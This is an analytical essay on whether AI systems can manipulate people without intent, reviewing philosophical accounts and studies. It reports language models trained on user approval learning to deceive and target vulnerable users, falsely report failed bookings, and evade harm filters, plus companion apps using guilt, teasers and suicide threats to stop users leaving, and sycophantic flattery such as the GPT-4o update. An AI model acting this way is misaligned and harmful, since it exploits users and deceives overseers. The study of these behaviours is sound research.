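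These examples show that manipulation cannot be a pure accident, but they don't show that it requires intent, as the sceptic claims. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a case that is neither an accident nor a plan to trick anyone. Some website software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically keeps whichever version sells more. That version may contain a dark pattern, a design feature that gets users to do something the company wants and they did not intend. The website's owner wanted sales and may never have looked at how the page achieved them. Klenk thinks the owner can still be said to act manipulatively, because the owner did not care how the page worked. A sceptic could call the owner negligent instead, but would then need to explain why the visitors' complaint sounds so much like a complaint about manipulation.

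The premise that machines have no intentions is also open to dispute. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) expects the dispute to last, and adds that even if everyone agreed that language models had intentions, it would be hard to tell what they were. People read each other's intentions using instinct, introspection and thousands of years of shared experience, none of which came from dealing with language models.

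In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) tries to make the question easier to answer by defining a "g-belief" or "g-desire" as any internal state that does the job of a belief or desire in guiding behaviour. Even a thermostat has very simple ones, since it registers that the room is cold and acts to warm it. Under these definitions, a booking assistant strategically deceives a customer if it makes her falsely believe that her flight is booked, it has registered that the booking failed, and its message results from a g-desire that she believe it succeeded and a g-belief that the message will make her believe this.

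A sceptic can fairly reply that a state found in thermostats is not the kind of intention that makes manipulation insulting. But Berger's proposal turns an assumption about machines into something researchers could investigate by examining how a model works internally. There are several ways to answer the sceptic without attributing intentions to machines.

### The people behind the machine

One answer is that the sceptic is right about machines, but this changes very little. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people covertly, so the manipulator is whoever uses the technology. A swindler who gets a language model to write a fake message from a child in distress manipulates the parent just as he would if he wrote it himself. The same goes for a company that instructs its AI companion to plead with users who want to leave.

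Often, though, nobody has the required intention. Tarsney imagines a political campaign that uses a model to write individual text messages to voters, some of which mislead them without the staff knowing. Even a company that is frank about its aims may have no particular message in mind. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said that its creators knew they were exploiting "a vulnerability in human psychology". In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk says the connection between such an intention and the actual influence on any one person is tenuous and probably opaque.

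Those who want to hold the company responsible can say that it should have known what its product was doing. That may well be true, but it is an accusation of negligence, and anyone who makes it gives up the idea that manipulation requires intention. If nobody meant anything by the companion's line, they still have to explain what else about it the company should have noticed.

### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

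Klenk argues that the line is manipulative because of what explains it. On his indifference account, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but whose method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. The manipulator need not want to mislead anyone. A fraudster, for example, wants the money and would tell the truth if that worked better. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

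Klenk's view is close to Gorin's view that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons", except that Klenk does not require anything to be deliberate. Klenk allows an aim to be a function. Making a subscription tiresome to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains the design even if no designer had that in mind. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. It selects videos that hold attention, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch them, so an extremist video serves that function as well as a cookery lesson if it holds attention equally well.

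The companion's line fits this account. The app produces it because the line kept earlier users from leaving. Klenk tentatively suggests checking such cases by comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. With that purpose, the companion could have just said "Have fun" to a user leaving to meet her friends.

Wording alone cannot show whether a statement is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Even the heart-attack warning could be manipulative if a health app gave such warnings because frightened people open the app more often.

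The main difficulty with the account is how much it covers. Advertisers choose music, colours and attractive faces largely because these sell things, so most advertising would count as manipulative. Some people will happily accept that, but it is harder to accept that dressing up for a job interview is manipulative. On this account it is, unless a smart suit counts as revealing that the applicant takes the job seriously. Klenk himself acknowledges a risk that every generative AI system would count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling good products from bad ones.

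That last worry has a partial answer. When a model merely continues a text, its output is not aimed at any effect on the reader, so it does not meet the first half of the definition. Once a company trains the model on people's ratings, its replies are aimed at an effect. Revealing reasons becomes part of their purpose if raters check facts and prefer clear explanations, but not if the only measure is whether the user stayed. Most products probably combine both measures, so indifference to revealing reasons would be a matter of degree, and Klenk gives no threshold. He also says that the idea of revealing reasons needs more work.

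### What people would choose with more time and information

Tarsney judges a statement by its effects on the people who receive it. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

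A person is in semi-ideal conditions when she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity (for instance, on the public internet) and has had enough time to think about the question, given its difficulty. Tarsney does not assume that she reasons well, draws the right conclusions or has unlimited time. He limits the conditions deliberately, so that researchers could put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they think.

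Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 30% chance that a coat will keep out heavy rain. If she read every test and review and took a weekend to consider them, she would put it at 60%. By this standard, a shopping assistant deceives her if it lowers her estimate to 20%, but not if it raises it to 50%. It also deceives her if it raises her estimate to 95%, because that leaves her 35 points away from her considered view instead of 30.

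For choices, the test compares what a user does with what she would otherwise have done. Suppose a companion app's message keeps her at home when she would otherwise have seen her friends. If she would think that worse on informed reflection, the message was manipulative, even if nobody intended this and even if she knew at the time what the app was doing.

This standard is stricter than the one people usually apply to each other. A lawyer may tell a jury that she is confident in her client's innocence when she is not, and a car maker may advertise a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks societies can tolerate such things because people expect them and are roughly equally persuasive. AI systems could upset this balance because they can write personal messages to millions of people at once, they may become much more persuasive than people,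 and users may come to trust them without checking. Tarsney trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular restaurants. He goes on to propose disclosure rules and software that adds context to misleading statements, both based on this standard.

Tarsney refers to what people would themselves endorse, rather than to what is true or good for them, to avoid paternalism. If the standard were only that people end up with justified beliefs, an AI system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly conclude that vaccines are generally safe. It could also exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them out of the house. He does not want AI systems to do either.

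However, somebody still has to decide what information is relevant, what order to present it in, and how much time is enough. Nobody can read everything available about vaccines, and a selection can steer people as effectively as a sales pitch. Tarsney's conditions therefore give some of the power to influence people to whoever sets up the test. He also estimates that evaluating a single model properly would take thousands of hours of human work, which is why he wants to automate much of it.

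The standard is also far from the ordinary meaning of manipulation. An assistant that misreads a timetable and sends someone to the station an hour late has moved her away from the choice she would endorse, but most people would call that a mistake rather than manipulation. The fitness coach's imaginary rival gets the user to go running, which he would endorse, so by this standard the trick may be deceptive without being manipulative. Tarsney could reply that he is proposing a rule for AI, not explaining an English word. It is a good rule for preventing outcome harm, but it misses some of the process harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 study of people in Britain, the US and India, measures the two kinds of harm separately.

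### Changing the concept to suit its uses

People already say that algorithms manipulate them. Pepp and her colleagues see two ways to respond. We could admit that we do not really know what we mean by this, or we could revise our understanding of manipulation to include such algorithms but still exclude cases like Daniel's. They prefer to revise it, and develop a view of manipulation without intention in "Manipulative Machines", a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022).

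Klenk explains that a broader criterion for good definitions might justify such a revision. By the narrow criterion, a definition is good if it captures all cases of manipulation and nothing else. By the broader one, the effects of using the definition also matter. For example, if manipulation is defined as hidden, the obvious remedy is to teach users to spot it, which shifts part of the burden from companies to their customers. A definition that required intention might leave designers with nothing to look for in a system that generates its own messages. Calling such a system manipulative could also bring it to the attention of the public and regulators.

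The danger is that people will define manipulation to suit their own purposes. A campaigner wants a definition that covers as many products as possible, and a provider wants one that excludes its own. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that covert influence and tricks are legitimate forms of persuasion. It would be absurd to revise the definition to agree with those users, so something other than usage and convenience has to constrain it.

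A revised concept of manipulation may also lose some of its moral force. If manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as something to operate, the wrong seems to lie in someone's attitude, and software may not have attitudes. Calling the companion's line manipulative would then not establish that it is wrong in the way Iago's hints are. It might be wrong because it harms the user, or because the company was careless about its product's effect on her, but each claim needs its own argument.

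### How a model learned to pick out vulnerable users

In early 2024, Klenk described systems that optimise their replies for influence as a future development. Later that year, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate those users, although the team had not instructed them to.

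The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. The experiment repeated a cycle of four steps.

1. The model replied to users in invented situations. Some wanted help with a habit such as gambling, some wanted to book a flight, some were considering something risky for the first time, and some asked political questions. Another language model had written almost 130,000 of these situations.
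2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so an even chance of a 6 or an 8 counted as 7.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. Training made replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely.

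When every simulated user was open to manipulation, the model became harmful within a few rounds, encouraging users to gamble, drink and steal. The booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to falsely report that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

Not every user would probably reward such replies, so the team divided the users with personal problems into two groups. Most rated sound advice highly, while the "gameable" users rated encouragement highly. A short profile described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the vast majority of users appropriately.

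A small example with invented ratings shows why. Suppose there are 160 users, of whom three are gameable.

| What the model does | Rating from 157 ordinary users | Rating from 3 gameable users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 8 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.1 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 8 | 9 | 8.0 |

Encouraging only the gameable users gives the highest average. Suppose that in an early round the model happens to encourage one of the three and gives the other two sound advice. The reply rated 9 is then among the ten best (a sixteenth of 160), and the two rated 3 are among the ten worst. Training then favours encouragement and discourages sound advice for people with that kind of profile. The average rating rises by only about a tenth of a point, which a company could easily take for a slight improvement in service.

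The model also learned to target gameable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of gameable and ordinary users, the profiles differed only in that gameable users liked red and ordinary users liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. In another version, the two groups began with identical descriptions, so the model could distinguish them only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with ordinary users. This targeting was much less precise than when the profiles contained an obvious cue.

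The obvious remedies worked poorly. The researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk customers out of booking, which is harder to detect.

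Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often expressed a willingness to deceive users for the users' own benefit. In rare cases it stated openly harmful motives. On Berger's scheme this might be initial evidence of intention, but it cannot settle whether the model intended anything because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced its answer.

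The experiment shows that training for approval can produce manipulation, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products. The users were simulated, and some situations were artificial, such as the booking tool that never worked. The models were small and dated from 2024, although the team found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team also cites a separate study from the same year in which training on ratings from real people taught models to mislead their raters in a lower-stakes setting. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou reported that harmful behaviour also emerges when models compete for an audience.

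Even so, the results count against the sceptic. The model gave harmful advice where this earned approval and mostly did not elsewhere, so the advice was not accidental in the way that a tall man's effect on strangers is. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, because the advice served to raise ratings rather than to reveal reasons. By Tarsney's standard it is manipulation whenever it leads users to do things they would reject on informed reflection, as most people would reject stealing medicines to pay for lottery tickets. A sceptic can still reserve the word for intentional acts, but will then need another word for influence that works by finding and exploiting people's weaknesses without anyone having planned it.

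### Who is responsible when nobody meant it

In 2023, a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, and his widow believes that he would still be alive without them. According to Krook, the chatbot had reinforced his despair about the climate and spoken of the two of them living together in heaven. In an open letter, academics argued that a human who behaved this way could have gone to prison for inciting suicide and failing to help a person in need. Krook notes that it may be impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. If responsibility required intent to harm, there might be nobody to hold responsible for such a death, even if the chatbot contributed to it.

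A provider can be responsible for manipulation it did not intend, because it decides what training rewards, what the model can find out about each user, and which version to release. A company that tells its model to make people feel guilty about leaving is plainly a manipulator. A company is not much better if it rewards long conversations, finds that the model has begun to use guilt, and carries on because revenue is up. A company that never checks is at least careless. Since the work of Williams and colleagues, it has been hard for a provider that trains on user approval to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. A provider that looked carefully and missed a rare pattern deserves less blame, but it should still correct the pattern once it knows.

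Krook's third component of manipulation is deniability. Training on feedback provides plenty of it, because a company can profit from manipulative replies that none of its employees wrote or read. If only intention counted, companies would have a reason not to investigate what their models do to the most suggestible 2% of their users. Average satisfaction scores would not reveal these effects, so companies would have to examine conversations with those users separately.

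In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk distinguishes behaving manipulatively from being manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way, and that technology can make such injustice possible. Applying this to a particular chat would require a fuller account of injustice. But the distinction means that a user who spent her savings because a chatbot encouraged her to could have a legitimate complaint, and perhaps a claim to get her money back, before anyone has established what the company knew.

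## Emotional appeals that keep people from leaving

When someone talks to a chatbot for an hour, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot kept them there or they wanted to talk. A goodbye removes much of the doubt because the person has said they want to leave. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), a radio-style report on companion apps, Julian De Freitas, who teaches marketing at Harvard Business School, gives this as his reason for studying goodbyes.

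In a series of studies in 2025, De Freitas and his colleagues examined what companion apps do when users try to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to software at all. On three apps, nearly a quarter of users did, and they were more likely to after a long conversation. The others presumably closed the app without giving it a chance to reply.

### What the apps replied

The team collected 200 replies from each of six apps. A simulated user exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers used a new account or a new conversation each time so the app could not draw on earlier tests. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, which offer many characters, they picked popular ones at random. Two people sorted the replies by hand and almost always agreed.

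Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellbeing, produced none. The researchers identified six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
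| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Teaser | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.

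The audit's best-known figure is that 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Claypool quotes it alongside the full count of six apps and 1,200 interactions, but it covers only the five apps that produced such replies (374 out of 1,000). Across all six, the figure is about 31%. Neither figure measures how often a typical user encounters these tactics, because the audit weighted every app equally, regardless of how many people use it.

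### How long each reply held people

To find out whether the tactics work, the team built a companion called Jessie on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. The team then used a pop-up to tell them that their required time was over and ask them to pick one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, in wording taken from the audit. The team did not test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye, which was rare. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They did not know that they would be paid for any extra time.

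People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the neutral farewell and 98 seconds after the teaser. The averages for the other four tactics ranged from 42 to 63 seconds. The differences between the neutral farewell and each of the five tactics were statistically significant.

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times. That figure refers to the number of messages sent, which started from a very low base of about one for every four people. With the teaser, people stayed about six times as long, or 82 seconds longer. If someone met a teaser every day and its effect never wore off, the extra time would add up to about eight hours a year. Times also varied widely around the averages, particularly for restraint, where a minority evidently stayed for several minutes while most people left quickly.

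Some of the effect may have nothing to do with manipulation. The neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care", closes the conversation, whereas all five tactics invite or provoke an answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted to save a recipe first, might also have kept people talking for a while, but the researchers did not test one. Participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to, not because they had decided to leave, so some may have been happy to continue, while others may have wanted to finish a paid task quickly.

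A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the teaser with the neutral farewell after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The teaser worked equally well after both, so it does not seem to depend on an established bond.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers asked people how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and tested which feelings could explain the extra engagement. Curiosity apparently explained only a small part of the teaser's effect. It accounted for six or seven extra seconds in the second experiment, whereas people had stayed 82 seconds longer after the teaser in the first. People in the second experiment rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100 after the teaser and 51 after the neutral farewell, but both groups rated how much they expected to enjoy a longer conversation at about 57. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of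 the five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. Angry people apparently sent a sharp reply and then left.

Guilt explained none of the effect. The team had partly expected this, since most people would not feel guilty about leaving after only 15 minutes' acquaintance. These results are less certain than the measurements of how long people stayed, because people rated their feelings only after they had stayed or left. Those who stayed may have inferred from staying that they were curious.

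The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had answered Jessie, 50 for each tactic. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Some 43% were polite, 31% curious and 15% annoyed. Politeness was most common after "You're leaving already?" (55%) and the plea (54%), but 44% still answered politely when Jessie grabbed them by the arm. One of them offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Others were less easily swayed, such as the person who told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

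People normally end a conversation together. Walking off while someone is asking a question is rude, so a question asked during a goodbye more or less obliges the other person to answer. When a companion app asks the question, each answer lets it send another message. The students who politely overrated their computers in the 1990s may have been a fluke, but these users were courteous even to a program that had just pressed them to stay.

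The figures still don't show that politeness kept people in the chat. They cover only those who answered, and the team did not measure politeness the way it measured curiosity and guilt. People may just have been polite in messages they would have sent anyway.

Knowing that Jessie was a machine did not stop people from being polite. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that this "doesn't change how our brain works in response". Karpas traces the plea back to the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy containing a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults became devoted to their Tamagotchis without believing they were alive.

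### Why complaints miss the teaser

After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's farewell on Reddit, where others called theirs "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to former partners. This prompted the researchers to ask how such replies might harm a company. They showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked, among other things, whether they would stop using it and whether they would criticise it to others. The table shows their answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, beside the results of the first experiment.

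| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Would stop using the app | Would criticise it to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Teaser | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

The teaser held people longest, but it provoked no more backlash than the neutral reply and made people no more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. A provider that watched only session lengths, complaints and cancellations would therefore have good reason to drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing, but not the teaser.

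De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation by teaser. But in his own follow-up, participants rated all five tactics, including the teaser, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Perhaps people notice more when they read a single exchange and answer questions about it than when they are in the middle of a chat. Or perhaps they notice the teaser and don't much mind.

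Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a later version of the research, adds that curiosity does less to keep people from leaving when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. People who recognise the manipulation in time therefore have some protection.

Two features of the follow-up may explain why it found no backlash against the teaser. The neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now", was much colder than the farewell in the first experiment and put a fair number of people off the app by itself. The teaser might have looked worse against a friendlier goodbye. Participants also read only one teaser, and someone who had stayed for ten of them and heard nothing worth staying for might well cancel.

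### Whether the companies planned it

Claypool calls manipulation by companion apps "largely a product of intentional design choices" and treats the farewell audit's findings as an egregious example. The audit recorded only the apps' replies, so it cannot establish that the manipulation was intentional. De Freitas and his colleagues leave open whether the tactics come from developers' instructions, from training or from optimising the model for some other goal. Flourish's companion says goodbye without these tactics, so the other companies could presumably have prevented the pleading, but they may never have instructed their apps to plead.

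The mix of tactics in the audit is weak evidence against careful planning. A company that had tuned its farewells to keep people talking should have ended up with many teasers, but these made up only 16% of manipulative replies. The most common tactic was premature exit, one of the two least effective in the experiment. A model trained on many stories about lovers who don't want to part might produce much the same mix without any tuning. Users also create some of the characters, and one written as a jealous vampire, for example, may resist goodbyes because that fits the role.

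Fixed buttons are better evidence of intent than generated replies because someone normally has to write their text. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a catalogue of 37 such patterns by Luria, Ruchika Joshi and Adinawa Adjagbodjou. One example is an app called Cute AI, which begs users not to leave and then offers them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". A milder case is OpenAI's pop-up encouraging ChatGPT users to take a break. According to the researchers, its only options were to keep chatting or to say that the reminder was helpful.

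### Goodbyes in longer relationships

People in the audit had exchanged four messages with the app, and those in the experiments had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, some for more than a year. Most also shared extracts from their chats.

One woman had decided to delete her companion after her exams, but she said their farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", and she wondered whether to keep the app. Another woman had grown tired of a possessive companion, which a user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book. When she tried to break up with it, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship.

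A third woman's companion would angrily block her after an argument, and she had to win it back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. None of the farewell experiments involved money, so they could not have revealed this kind of cost.

These interviews suggest that the experiments underestimate guilt. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that they felt obliged to look after their companions' feelings, and one spent her mornings swearing to her companion that she really loved it. However, interviews with 16 volunteers cannot show how common such experiences are. The researchers also approached some of them because they had written publicly about their relationships, and the participants chose which extracts to share.

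Larger collections of chats have a different weakness, which is that it's hard to tell what makes people stay. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic talk might keep people from leaving, but people who are infatuated with a chatbot will both flirt more and stay longer.

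We can't assume that apps make more emotional appeals to longer-term users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of three platforms, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks. The paper also criticizes audits that send every system the same fixed messages, because they cannot detect how replies change with the user or over time. The farewell audit has the same limitation, so it cannot show whether a companion app would make more or fewer appeals to someone who has confided in it every night for a year.

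### Which of the tactics are manipulation

The plea "I need you" closely resembles the invented companion's line about being lonely, and it counts as manipulation under nearly every account for the same reasons.

It is much more doubtful that "You're leaving already?" is manipulative. Hosts say it to their guests, and both sides understand it as a compliment. The compliment is hollow when it comes from an app after four messages, but the pressure is slight, and someone who takes it as a pleasantry has not acquired a false belief. Replies of this kind, classed as "premature exit", were the largest category. Excluding them would lower the headline figure for manipulative replies at the five apps from 37% to roughly a quarter.

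Pressure to respond exploits good manners, which are hardly a weakness, so it doesn't fit Rudinow's definition well. Renzo's account fits better, because the user answers to avoid hurting someone's feelings, which is the wrong reason if there is nobody to hurt.

Whether the teaser is manipulative depends largely on what follows it. A companion that then reminds the user about tomorrow's dentist appointment has given her a reason to stay a moment longer. If the teaser appears only because curious people stay, and the model then makes up something to follow it, it is manipulation on Klenk's account. Whether it fails Tarsney's test is less clear, since many people, on reflection, might not mind the 82 seconds.

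Of the five tactics in the experiments, restraint provoked the most backlash, and the best predictor of backlash was how manipulative people thought the reply was. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. On that view, restraint should be the least manipulative of the five because it is done openly. Most people evidently do not think that manipulation has to be hidden. In a vampire romance that the user has chosen, though, a reply that uses restraint may be part of the fun.

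*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test in which a language model searches conversations for "engagement hooks", makes a similar allowance. It counts cliffhangers, guilt and even "Come back anytime" as hooks, but allows all of them if the user explicitly asked for a companion. That seems right for the invitation to come back but too generous for guilt, because a user who asks for a companion has not asked to be made to feel bad about leaving.

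De Freitas and his colleagues used enjoyment to check whether the tactics were manipulative. If people had stayed because they were having a good time, the team would have been readier to see the extra minutes as a benefit. But people can stay for a good reason without enjoying it, as the man with chest pains would if a health chatbot stopped him from logging off to lie down. They can also enjoy being manipulated, for example by a companion chatbot that keeps them up until two in the morning with well-aimed compliments.

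## Flattery and dependence that users welcome

A companion chatbot can keep a user up until two in the morning with compliments that she enjoys at the time and keeps asking for. It doesn't need to plead with her or make her feel guilty, so objections to those tactics don't apply. Any objection has to explain what is wrong with giving people something they enjoy.

### Pleased now, sorry later, better off anyway

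A reply can satisfy a user at the time but not be what she would want if she were well informed and had thought it over. Her welfare, meaning how well her life actually goes, is distinct from both.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives a message that the chatbot had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Suppose one of them had asked for a message to his girlfriend after a row, thought the draft was perfect and sent it, but by evening wished he had used his own words. If the message ended a relationship that had been making him miserable for a year, he would be better off despite his regret.

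People can also be satisfied and feel no regret even when they are worse off. In about 50 other cases, users came to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed. Some lost money or fell out with people close to them, but most continued to believe the falsehoods.

User ratings reflect only the harm that users notice. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret.

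### How approval turns into flattery

Training on people's ratings rewards whatever pleases them at the time, so it can teach a model to agree with them. Most developers combine ratings with other measures of a good reply, called reward signals, and the model's behavior depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. Suppose a writer asks a chatbot for feedback on a weak short story. The scores below are invented.

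| Reply | Accuracy | Users' approval | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 60:40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid reply when accuracy carries four-fifths of the weight, but the flattering one when accuracy carries three-fifths. This happens even though accuracy still counts for more than approval and nobody has asked for flattery.

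Training a reward model to favour honest replies may not be enough to stop chatbots from taking over users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit this behaviour. For each, they generated 32 replies and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select one. The selected replies took over the user's judgement about as often as replies picked at random.

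### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

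The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, much as in the short story example. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of its users sometimes made the flattery worse. This was an early assessment, and the company gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

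Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models "has an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic".

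In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over such problems even when user tests look good. The second promise seems more useful, because measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch flattery that people grow tired of, but not flattery that they never see through. The April update was blatant enough for OpenAI to withdraw it within days, but a model that overpraised everyone slightly might have stayed in use.

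### Agreeable advice after a quarrel

Flattery about a short story may do little damage, but flattery about a person's behaviour has higher stakes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this second kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's verdict had gone against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

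The Decoder quotes an example in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human answer was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The team then ran three experiments to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows how much agreeable replies changed people's answers compared with disagreeing ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

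| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages people wrote to the other person in the quarrel also changed. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disagreeing reply, and 50% after an agreeable one. This may be partly because the agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often.

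People nevertheless preferred the chatbot that took their side. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more and, in the live chat, were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for such questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

Neither a warm, chatty style nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to apologise. A chatbot can therefore be friendly without causing this harm, and a provider that made its chatbot sound colder without changing the advice would not fix the problem.

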